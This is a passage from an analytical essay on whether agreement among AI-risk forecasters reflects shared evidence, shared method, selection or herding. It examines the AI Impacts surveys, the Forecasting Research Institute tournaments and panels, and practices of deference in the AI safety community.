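2. The other half sees the same four and a sensitive fifth one, such as "I think our main forecast is wrong".
3. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share who agree with the fifth statement. Averages of 2.1 and 2.4 would imply 30%.

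Nobody can tell from a count which statements a person agreed with, unless the count is zero or the maximum. But the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If the counts in each half have a standard deviation of about 1, a survey of 400 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take more than 6,000 people, which is more than many expert fields have.

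The method can also introduce error. Timothy Frye and colleagues (2017) used lists to ask Russians about Vladimir Putin and estimated his support at about 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. When they tried the method on statements people had no reason to lie about, it seemed to lower agreement slightly, so some of the gap may have come from the format rather than from fear.

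A survey can also ask people to predict their colleagues' answers. If 45% privately doubt the forecast but the average guess is that only 15% do, members have misjudged one another, as the men in Riyadh did. This suggests that members are not sharing their doubts. It does not prove that anyone is afraid to, because they may never have had a reason to discuss the forecast.

### The truth serum and the "surprisingly popular" answer

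Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) is a method for rewarding honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, so it earns points if it is more common than the group expected. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on a person's own opinion being evidence about what others think, so people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do.

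Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) turned the idea into a rule that selects whichever answer is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it.

To see why this can work, suppose a project is equally likely to succeed or fail, and a familiar argument makes most people optimistic. Private evidence points to success for 90% of people if the project will succeed, and for 60% if it will fail. Everyone knows these percentages, but nobody knows whether the project will succeed.

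A person whose evidence points to success puts the chance of success at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, so she answers yes. She expects a yes from 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of the group. A person whose evidence points to failure puts the chance of success at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. He answers no, and expects a yes from 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. Averaging the predictions over everyone gives:

| | Project will succeed | Project will fail |
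|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction of that share | 77% | 73% |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes (wrong) |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Yes | No (right) |

If the project will fail, yes still wins the vote, but with 13 points fewer than people predicted, so the rule picks no. The truth serum also gives each person a reason to be honest here. Someone whose evidence points to success can expect a score of about 0.02 for answering yes and −0.33 for answering no. Someone whose evidence points to failure can expect −0.12 for yes and 0.17 for no.

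Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on questions with known answers, including US state capitals, the prices of artworks and the diagnosis of skin lesions. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. But the rule works only if people understand roughly how evidence spreads through their group. If they have all read only the same misleading report, they will all give the same answer and expect everyone else to give it. No answer will then be more popular than predicted, so the rule can't detect the mistake.

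Suppressed dissent causes a more serious problem. Suppose that 40% of a group privately doubt the project, nobody says so, and everyone guesses that 10% have doubts. Doubt is then surprisingly popular by 30 points, whether the project will succeed or fail. This gap exists because the doubters kept quiet, so the rule will select their view even when it is wrong. A surprisingly popular minority view is good evidence that people misjudged their colleagues, but an investigator needs other evidence to conclude that the minority is right.

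### What silence and open dissent can mean

People who say nothing may agree, may not care, or may think the question is outside their expertise. A survey should offer these as separate answers. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers have publicly endorsed a forecast, and an anonymous survey finds that 10 of the other 50 disagree, 10 agree and 30 have no opinion. Of those 50, only the 10 who disagree could have been suppressing dissent, and even they may have stayed silent because writing a public objection takes time rather than out of fear.

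Critics who complain that nobody listens may be facing pressure, or others may have answered their arguments years ago and seen no reason to do so again. An investigator can check whether anyone published a reply. In the beta amyloid literature, most authors left out the contrary results rather than answering them. Researchers who have published a detailed reply can reasonably move on until the critic offers something new.

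Surveys also miss people who have left. Suppose 40 of an organisation's 100 researchers doubt its forecast and 30 of these resign. An anonymous survey of the remaining 70 will find 14% with doubts, even if every answer is honest. Contacting former members can fill part of the gap, though some may have signed confidentiality terms, as has happened at AI companies.

A group can have a few well-known critics and many silent ones, so open dissent does not prove that people can dissent freely. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, found that members of the Federal Reserve's committee who dissented had significantly less influence on policy at later meetings. Those who still dissent may be the ones who feel most strongly or have least to lose, like the first person in Kuran's example, who spoke out even though nobody else would.

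A majority can still be right when dissent has been held back. Suppose all twelve members of a committee say publicly that a project will succeed, but a secret ballot then shows eight expecting success and four expecting failure. If each member's private judgement is independent and right 70% of the time, and success and failure were equally likely at the outset, the chance of success is over 99.99% if the public vote is taken at face value, but about 97% given the secret ballot. A secret ballot of seven to five would lower it to 84%. The public vote made the committee look far more certain than it was, but the majority is still probably right.

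## How far estimates of AI risk agree, and what their authors have in common

Estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ enormously, so there is less consensus to explain than one might expect from talk of herding. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, one participant in twenty put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about one in a million or lower, and another one in twenty put it at 37% or higher. These figures exclude seven participants who said zero.

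Estimates do agree in some narrower ways. The median answer in one series of surveys has barely changed since 2016, and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have tended to move earlier together.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in California, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the general version, 5% for a version limited to the next hundred years, and 10% for a version about humans failing to control AI systems. The means were higher, between 14% and 19%, because some respondents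 gave very high probabilities.

AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15%. The group ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by June 2026.

Two other surveys asked different questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is based on a survey emailed to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, which asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, asked researchers in the summer of 2024 to name their main worry in their own words.

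| Survey | People contacted | Responses analysed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | About 20,000 | 2,778 | Median risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 77% agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% that such risks are overstated |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 3% name existential risk as their main worry |

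The 3% and the 5% are compatible, because a researcher may think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the London team labelled the answers. Karanam, who did most of the labelling, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. Adding the answers about control, advanced AI and human disempowerment brings the total to about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers had more than one of these labels. Even the most common worry, malicious use, was at 11%, too low to count as a consensus.

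Field describes two clusters of belief. In one, people see AI as a controllable tool that its users can switch off, and think that others exaggerate the risks. In the other, they expect advanced AI to develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. The clusters are based on correlations between answers, some as low as 0.25, so opinion may vary continuously rather than divide into two camps. The figures for AI safety researchers also come from very few people. Their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

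Researchers who knew less about AI safety tended to be less concerned. Many knew little: 63% of the sample had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Perhaps the arguments persuade those who read them, which would be shared evidence. But people who are already worried may be more likely to look for the arguments (selection), or people may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from colleagues, which could be herding. Asking people once, as this survey and the other two did, cannot show which explanation is right. Respondents answered privately, without seeing one another's answers, but nobody recorded what they had heard beforehand.

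### Whether the questions produced the answers

Several researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey when it came out. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said he declined to take part because many questions took the perspective of people worried about extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability implies that they can predict such events and hides how uncertain they are.

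Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that researchers gave similar figures whichever version of the survey they saw. Half the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but thinks they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

The wording affects some answers a great deal. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, it didn't reach 50% until 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks. The risk figures have a smaller inconsistency. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from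 AI in general, yet it had the higher median. Different people answered the two versions, so each person may still have been consistent.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among members of the public. When its researchers asked for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage, the answers were almost a million times lower. The odds version also came with examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, which may have encouraged small numbers. Grace doubts that the format explains the 5%, because someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good reply to the suggestion that people rounded up, but it doesn't rule out that a percentage scale makes people think of larger probabilities in the first place. Assigning AI researchers at random to one of the two formats would test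 this.

Rounding is a shared method that can make different estimates look the same. Two researchers who put the risk at 4% and 7% may both write 5% because it is a round number, even if neither has heard of the other.

The median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys has been 5% on at least one question in every published wave since 2016. By 2023 respondents could have copied this figure from earlier reports, and the invitation linked to past surveys, though Grace points out that the linked pages did not feature extinction prominently. But the median was already 5% in 2016, when there was no earlier wave to copy. That makes shared method a better explanation than copying for the stable figure, although a similar balance of evidence in each year could also have produced it. AI Impacts could check for copying by leaving the links out of half the invitations.

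### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As Hadshar reports, it involved 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts about the near future. Because participants gave estimates before and after hearing from one another, the tournament provides better evidence about influence than the surveys do. It had four stages:

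1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them online with people of their own type. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, superforecasters joined other superforecasters, and experts joined other experts.
3. Superforecasters and experts worked together in mixed teams.
4. Teams read the arguments of other teams and could revise their forecasts again.

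The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. They could not pay for accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Risk from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.38% | 3% |

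*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. By contrast, the Swiss students who saw one another's guesses about population density and crime converged within a few rounds. The tournament's result therefore counts against the idea that people who estimate AI risk readily move towards whatever number they see. It is much less informative about influence within each group, because both experts and superforecasters may have adopted their colleagues' views years earlier. The organisers could check whether team members influenced one another during the tournament by comparing the spread of forecasts within each team before and after the second stage.

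Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought because their forecasts about 2100 wouldn't be tested any time soon. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If those who left were the easiest to persuade, the tournament would understate how much people can change their minds.

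Selection probably explains part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and time, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of the movement regard AI as a leading threat. The 42% figure covers experts on every risk in the tournament, not just AI, and neither figure shows whether people joined the movement because they were worried or became worried after joining.

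Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk themselves. Among the AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. Superforecasters predicted others' forecasts better than experts did, mainly because they were good at predicting one another. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their skill at this may reflect familiarity more than judgement. Their closeness is also a reason to count their agreement as fewer independent opinions than there are superforecasters.

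The participants most concerned about AI overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. The men in Riyadh had made the opposite mistake, underestimating how many of their peers shared their view. Someone whose colleagues nearly all worry about AI could overestimate concern among people in general, even if she had formed her own view independently. The mistake therefore suggests that these participants mostly know people who share their concern, but it doesn't show how they all came to agree.

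### Forecasts whose answers are now known

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

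A surprise pushes forecasters' errors in the same direction whether or not they have talked, so the tournament's shared underestimate of AI progress does not establish herding. Participants who extrapolated from the same benchmark scores in 2022 would have missed what came next even if they had worked separately. They also did not underestimate technology in general, since both groups expected green hydrogen to become cheaper, and carbon capture to expand faster, than actually happened. The shared error on AI is compatible with common evidence, a common method of extrapolation or herding, and the results cannot distinguish among them.

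Participants did not all make the same mistakes on the resolved questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which would have been impossible if everyone's errors had been identical. But this gain was measured across subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, so the errors about AI may still have been strongly correlated.

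The results do not show which group to trust about AI risk. On questions in the experts' own fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the more accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise with eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to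 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to arguments they had heard during the project.

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement did not persist simply because they had seen different arguments. They also agreed that AI able to outdo humans at nearly all economically important thinking would probably exist by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They gave similar chances of AI doing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group). Much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the concerned group expected this in about 2045.

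The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The members of each group therefore seem to share a method. A commenter on the results objected that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theoretical arguments, so the concerned participants may not favour such arguments on other subjects. If that is right, their method could result from their conclusion instead of leading to it.

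Recruitment also guaranteed some agreement within each group. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists referred the concerned experts. The collaboration therefore gives good reason to attribute similarity within the groups to selection and perhaps shared method, but none to attribute it to copying during the project.

Participants did expect their peers to influence them in future. For each group, one of the most informative events would be its own peers changing their minds about AI risk. Participants could be deferring to their peers, or they may expect them to change their minds only if there is strong new evidence.

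### Forecasts that move together

Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' estimate of when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime, which gave researchers good reason to revise their views without consulting one another. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, so the two surveys did not sample the same population.

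The estimates of risk hardly changed. General alarm might have moved both the dates and the risk estimates, whereas better AI models are more direct evidence about dates. This favours shared evidence over herding, but only slightly, because when people answer in round numbers, a small rise in concern may not move the median.

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel in 2025 that questions the same people repeatedly, which avoids the problem of a changing sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

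In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average ratings from people who answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
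|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The averages all rose, but about 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier rating. Of all participants, 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point. The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17.

The superforecasters ended up almost exactly where the experts had been nine months earlier. The institute publishes the panel's forecasts, so the superforecasters could have been following the experts. But superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than experts in the earlier tournament, so they should have revised their forecasts more in response to the same news, even if they ignored the experts. The experts moved away from the superforecasters' earlier average. Two rounds of forecasts from two groups are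 too few to tell whether the superforecasters followed the experts or responded to the same evidence.

There was plenty of shared evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. When the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

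People who follow AI closely would probably have seen results like these, so if several forecasters moved their dates earlier soon afterwards, that alone would not be a sign of herding.

The institute could treat the announcement on 8 May as a small natural experiment, comparing forecasts that panel members submitted just before and just after it to estimate how much one piece of public news changes people's forecasts. However, few answers may have come in over three days, and people who respond near a deadline may differ from the rest.

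News about AI progress can also change estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June, panel members estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose that several experts hold these views and consider only slow and rapid progress. If each gives rapid progress a 25% chance, each will put the overall risk at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If a new measurement persuades each of them separately to raise that chance to 50%, their estimates will all rise to 6%. An outsider would see several experts become more worried in the same week, although none had looked at the others' estimates.

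### Applying a timing test to AI forecasts

The American pollsters' task force used a timing test that checks whether an estimate is closer to earlier estimates than to later ones. The same test could help here, but nobody seems to have published one for AI forecasts. The results would be harder to interpret than they were for polls, because voters' opinions were fairly stable in 2024 while AI forecasts have been changing.

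Suppose the typical forecast for the arrival of some kind of advanced AI moves one year earlier every month. In June, without looking at anyone else's forecast, a researcher settles on a date that matches the typical one. She publishes it in September, when it is three years later than the typical forecast. Her date is 1.5 years from the average forecast of the three months before publication and 4.5 years from the average of the three months after. Because it is closer to the earlier forecasts, she will appear to have copied them, even though she was only slow to publish.

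To avoid this, an investigator would need to know when each forecaster last revised their estimate and, ideally, which other forecasts they had seen by then. The investigator could also track estimates between major announcements. If people who have just seen a prominent forecast keep moving towards it when there is no new evidence about AI, while people who have not seen it do not move, influence is a better explanation than shared evidence. It would still not be herding if the forecast came with a good argument that persuaded them.

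Annual surveys such as the one in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* could supply some of the data, and researchers can score the forecasts after a year. But forecasting the end of the year gets easier as the year goes on, so early and late answers would differ even if respondents never saw one another's answers.

### Surveys of people invited for their concern

Selection is most obvious when the respondents belong to a group that exists because of AI risk. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed people who were going to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the usual median among AI researchers.

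They still disagreed about the risk, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%, but were much closer on timing. Asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to automate more than 90% of jobs, half of them gave a date between 2031 and 2036. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the answers on automating all occupations ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differ and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, but the difference in spread is so large that it probably also reflects who answered.

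A critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of leaders in the field. Some of the memos urged more work on the danger that a few people might use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that work. An organiser agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but replied that the memos that got the most attention were largely those attendees had voted for, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

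The complaint is about both selection and influence, which need separate tests. To test for influence, the organisers could compare people's answers from before and after the memos went out. If support for the memos' priority was just as high beforehand, the memos did not create it. To measure selection, the organisers would have to ask people they had not invited the same questions. Another commenter named several groups that the summit might represent poorly, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. Judging by the published results, selection clearly explains much of the high median, but nobody can tell whether the memos had any effect.

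Selection can have a large effect. If 20% of researchers think the risk is above 10% and are ten times as likely as the others to join an AI safety organisation, they will make up 2 / (2 + 0.8), or 71%, of its members from the day it opens.

It is less clear that selection affects the surveys of researchers in general. AI Impacts received responses from 15% of the people it contacted, and half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, so only 7.5% of those contacted are known to hold that view. In principle, everyone who ignored the invitation could have disagreed. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median risk was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

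That last result is the strongest, because people with little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken part to raise an alarm. A tendency for worried people to take part is therefore a poor explanation for the 5%. But the figure may still not be a considered judgement, since someone who has hardly thought about a question may be especially likely to repeat a number she has heard or pick a round one.

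The London survey may have had a larger problem of this kind. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, and about 5% of the people they contacted finished the survey, compared with 14% for AI Impacts. They acknowledge that people who chose to answer were probably not representative. Nobody knows which way this would have shifted the 3%.

### Reliance on the same AI models

Forecasters who have never met may still have asked the same AI model to explain the arguments or check their reasoning. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and wrong answers are random, two wrong models should match only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when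 different companies had built them, so two forecasters who use rival models may get less independent advice than they suppose.

If this makes forecasts alike, the cause is a shared method, or a shared source like the report in the 70% example. It cannot explain the results of the persuasion tournament, because participants made their last revisions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of them later said that GPT-4 would have helped with reading about unfamiliar fields. Participants in the expert panel have had such help available from the start, but nobody seems to have measured how much they use it or how it affects their risk estimates.

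Researchers also use AI models to design surveys and write up the results. Field had Anthropic's model Claude extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews, then turned the most important ones into statements for respondents to rate. The summit survey's organisers had Claude write most of their report and checked its claims by hand. If several research teams use the same model to choose which objections to ask about, they could all leave out the same one.

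An organiser of a forecasting panel could measure how AI models affect estimates by randomly assigning participants to use one model, a different one or none. If people using the same model give more similar forecasts than people using none, the model is causing the extra similarity. Comparing only the two models' users would not be enough, since both models might shift forecasts in the same direction.

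## Deference and dissent among people who study AI risk

Many people who study AI risk say openly that they take some of their views from others, which pollsters rarely admit to doing. They call this deference, which means adopting a view because someone they trust holds it. Deference is herding only when a person gives the other person's view more weight than her evidence supports. Her evidence includes what she knows about the other person's expertise and record.

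### Whose forecasts people rely on

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that everything people knew about when advanced AI would arrive came from the same ten or so people, and that they were still treating one another's forecasts as independent. That October, Clarke helped run a survey to find out whom they relied on. Ninety-one users of two online forums popular with effective altruists and AI safety researchers named the three people they deferred to most, in order.

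The two most common answers were the respondent's own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk, came next, and everyone else was far behind. Weighting first choices more heavily than third choices changed the order slightly but left the same people at the top.

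These five people were not five independent sources. The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. In 2020 Cotra estimated when AI might match human abilities by comparing the computing power needed to train it with various biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, drew on her report for his own 2021 forecast, along with a survey of AI researchers and other reports by his colleagues. A respondent who put Cotra first and Karnofsky second was therefore partly counting Cotra's views twice.

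Respondents who named their own judgement may have deferred more than their answers showed. One person who thought they had probably given this answer later wrote that much of their view had come from spending time with a group and picking up its beliefs. People in these circles also admire independence, so they may claim more of it than they have. But someone who named Cotra may have checked her assumptions and found them convincing.

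Anyone could take part, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent the forums' users, let alone everyone who works on AI risk. The organisers also didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name. The survey is good evidence that many respondents relied on a few forecasters, but it can't show that they did so too much.

### When deferring makes sense, and how it leads to double counting

In May 2022 a researcher in the effective altruism movement wrote that deferring makes sense when somebody else can judge a question better and you want the answer more than the practice of working it out. It also suits beginners, provided they keep asking why the view they adopted might be right. The researcher distinguished this from deferring to authority, as when an employee follows a plan she would not have chosen. Large projects need people to defer in this way, but it causes trouble when they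 mistake the plan's assumptions for their own beliefs.

Suppose the director of an organisation plans on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will arrive by 2030. A new employee adopts this assumption for her job, and a year later she gives 2030 as her own forecast. If her colleagues do the same, a survey of the staff will count the director's assumption once for every employee.

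Double counting can also happen when everyone has deferred sensibly. Suppose that one forecaster has evidence that doubles the odds of AGI arriving by 2040, and four colleagues with no evidence of their own adopt that forecaster's view. A newcomer who starts at even odds should be at 67% after talking to all five. If she treats their views as independent, she will double the odds five times and reach 97%. She could avoid the mistake if the four colleagues told her whose view they were repeating, which is what Clarke asked people to do.

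Borrowed views also go out of date. Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022. Anyone who had adopted the 2050 forecast and missed the change would have kept repeating a view she no longer held.

Some effective altruists disliked the advice on deferring. One critic found it alarming when the movement's leaders and funders already had so much influence. When this critic argued for a different way of measuring wellbeing, people often said they could think of no objection but would stick with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They may have had good reason to think that GiveWell had considered more than they had. But if no argument could have changed their minds, their agreement provided no evidence beyond GiveWell's own judgement.

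According to another, more optimistic reply, newcomers tend to defer to established members, who gain status by disagreeing with one another. Opinions therefore pass mainly from established members to newcomers and are less likely to come back to their source looking like confirmation. That would reduce one kind of double counting, but it would not help the newcomer in the example, who reaches 97% even though all the influence runs from one forecaster to her colleagues.

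People may not know when they are deferring. Someone replying to Clarke pointed out that a person can believe a technical argument persuaded her when she would have accepted almost any argument from that speaker. Clarke admitted to having done this often. Asking people why they changed their minds therefore can't fully separate deference from shared evidence. An investigator could learn more by showing the same argument to two randomly chosen groups, with a famous name attached for only one of them.

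### Two claims traced to their sources

Evan Gaensbauer described a chain of deference in another reply to Clarke. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When he asked why, they said smart people they trusted had told them. He then spoke to a couple of those people, who said they had heard it from others, and that it came from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning.

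By Gaensbauer's account, Hassabis's prediction proved right about a year later. That makes him seem like a good person to follow, but a dozen repetitions of his prediction still don't count as a dozen pieces of evidence. Gaensbauer was writing from memory four years after the conversations and could no longer remember what the prediction was, so nobody can check how it spread.

A claim about what researchers believe is easier to trace. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that, in a survey of more than 700 academics and researchers, half had put the chance of human extinction from AI, or a similarly severe loss of power, at 10% or more. The figure came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, and other writers and speakers repeated it.

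As in 2023, the median was 10% for the version about losing control of AI, which only about a fifth of respondents answered, and 5% for the general version. On a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The essay's "half" was therefore about right for that question, but the essay's wording matched the extinction questions, which fewer people saw. AI Impacts explains that by 2023 everyone who completed the survey had answered two such questions, out of four possible wordings.

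Ten articles that quote the figure may all rely on the same survey. But hundreds of people answered that survey separately, whereas the dozen people in 2018 were apparently all repeating one man. Counting the documents behind a claim is therefore not enough, because a single document may contain one person's judgement or many people's.

### Criticism from inside AI safety

The research organisation FAR AI published *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2024, based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the field had made, four said people did not think enough for themselves. Ole Jorgensen thought there were "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". Alex Turner complained of hero worship. Jamie Bernardi was concerned that a field with growing influence on AI policy relied on the judgement of so few people.

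Other criticisms were more common. Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, mainly those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and eight thought it too insular. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, while two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer had expected less opposition to these views and concluded the field was more divided than an outsider might think.

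The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the sample probably contains more dissent than the field does. But everybody interviewed took the possibility of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and several people criticised. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the other 13 did not necessarily think people were independent enough. Most of the critics let the interviewer use their names, which suggests that they did not expect to suffer much for speaking, but people who did might have declined to be interviewed.

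In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen writes that he chose to work on the theory of how an AI system should make decisions mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it. He wishes he had said so when people asked him in 2016, though he could also have truthfully given technical reasons. He thinks that Yudkowsky's influence led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. He also calls the apparent consensus that AGI is less than a decade away "somewhat unreal", since many people hold that view only because others do.

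Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on AI risk, replied that several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements had looked wrong at the time. Dai had said so in posts and comments, and wanted to know why others had deferred at all. Those posts are more useful than either man's present view of the episode because their dates and replies show who objected before the results were in and whether anyone answered.

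*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) provides evidence that does not depend on memory. The survey covered about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The researchers said how much they agreed with a series of statements, then how much they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed.

| Subject | What most respondents thought | What they expected of the community |
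|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Did not expect it | That it generally expected AGI |
| Advancing AI and making it safe | Compatible | That it saw them as incompatible |
| Most promising research | Testing AI models and studying how they work internally | The same |

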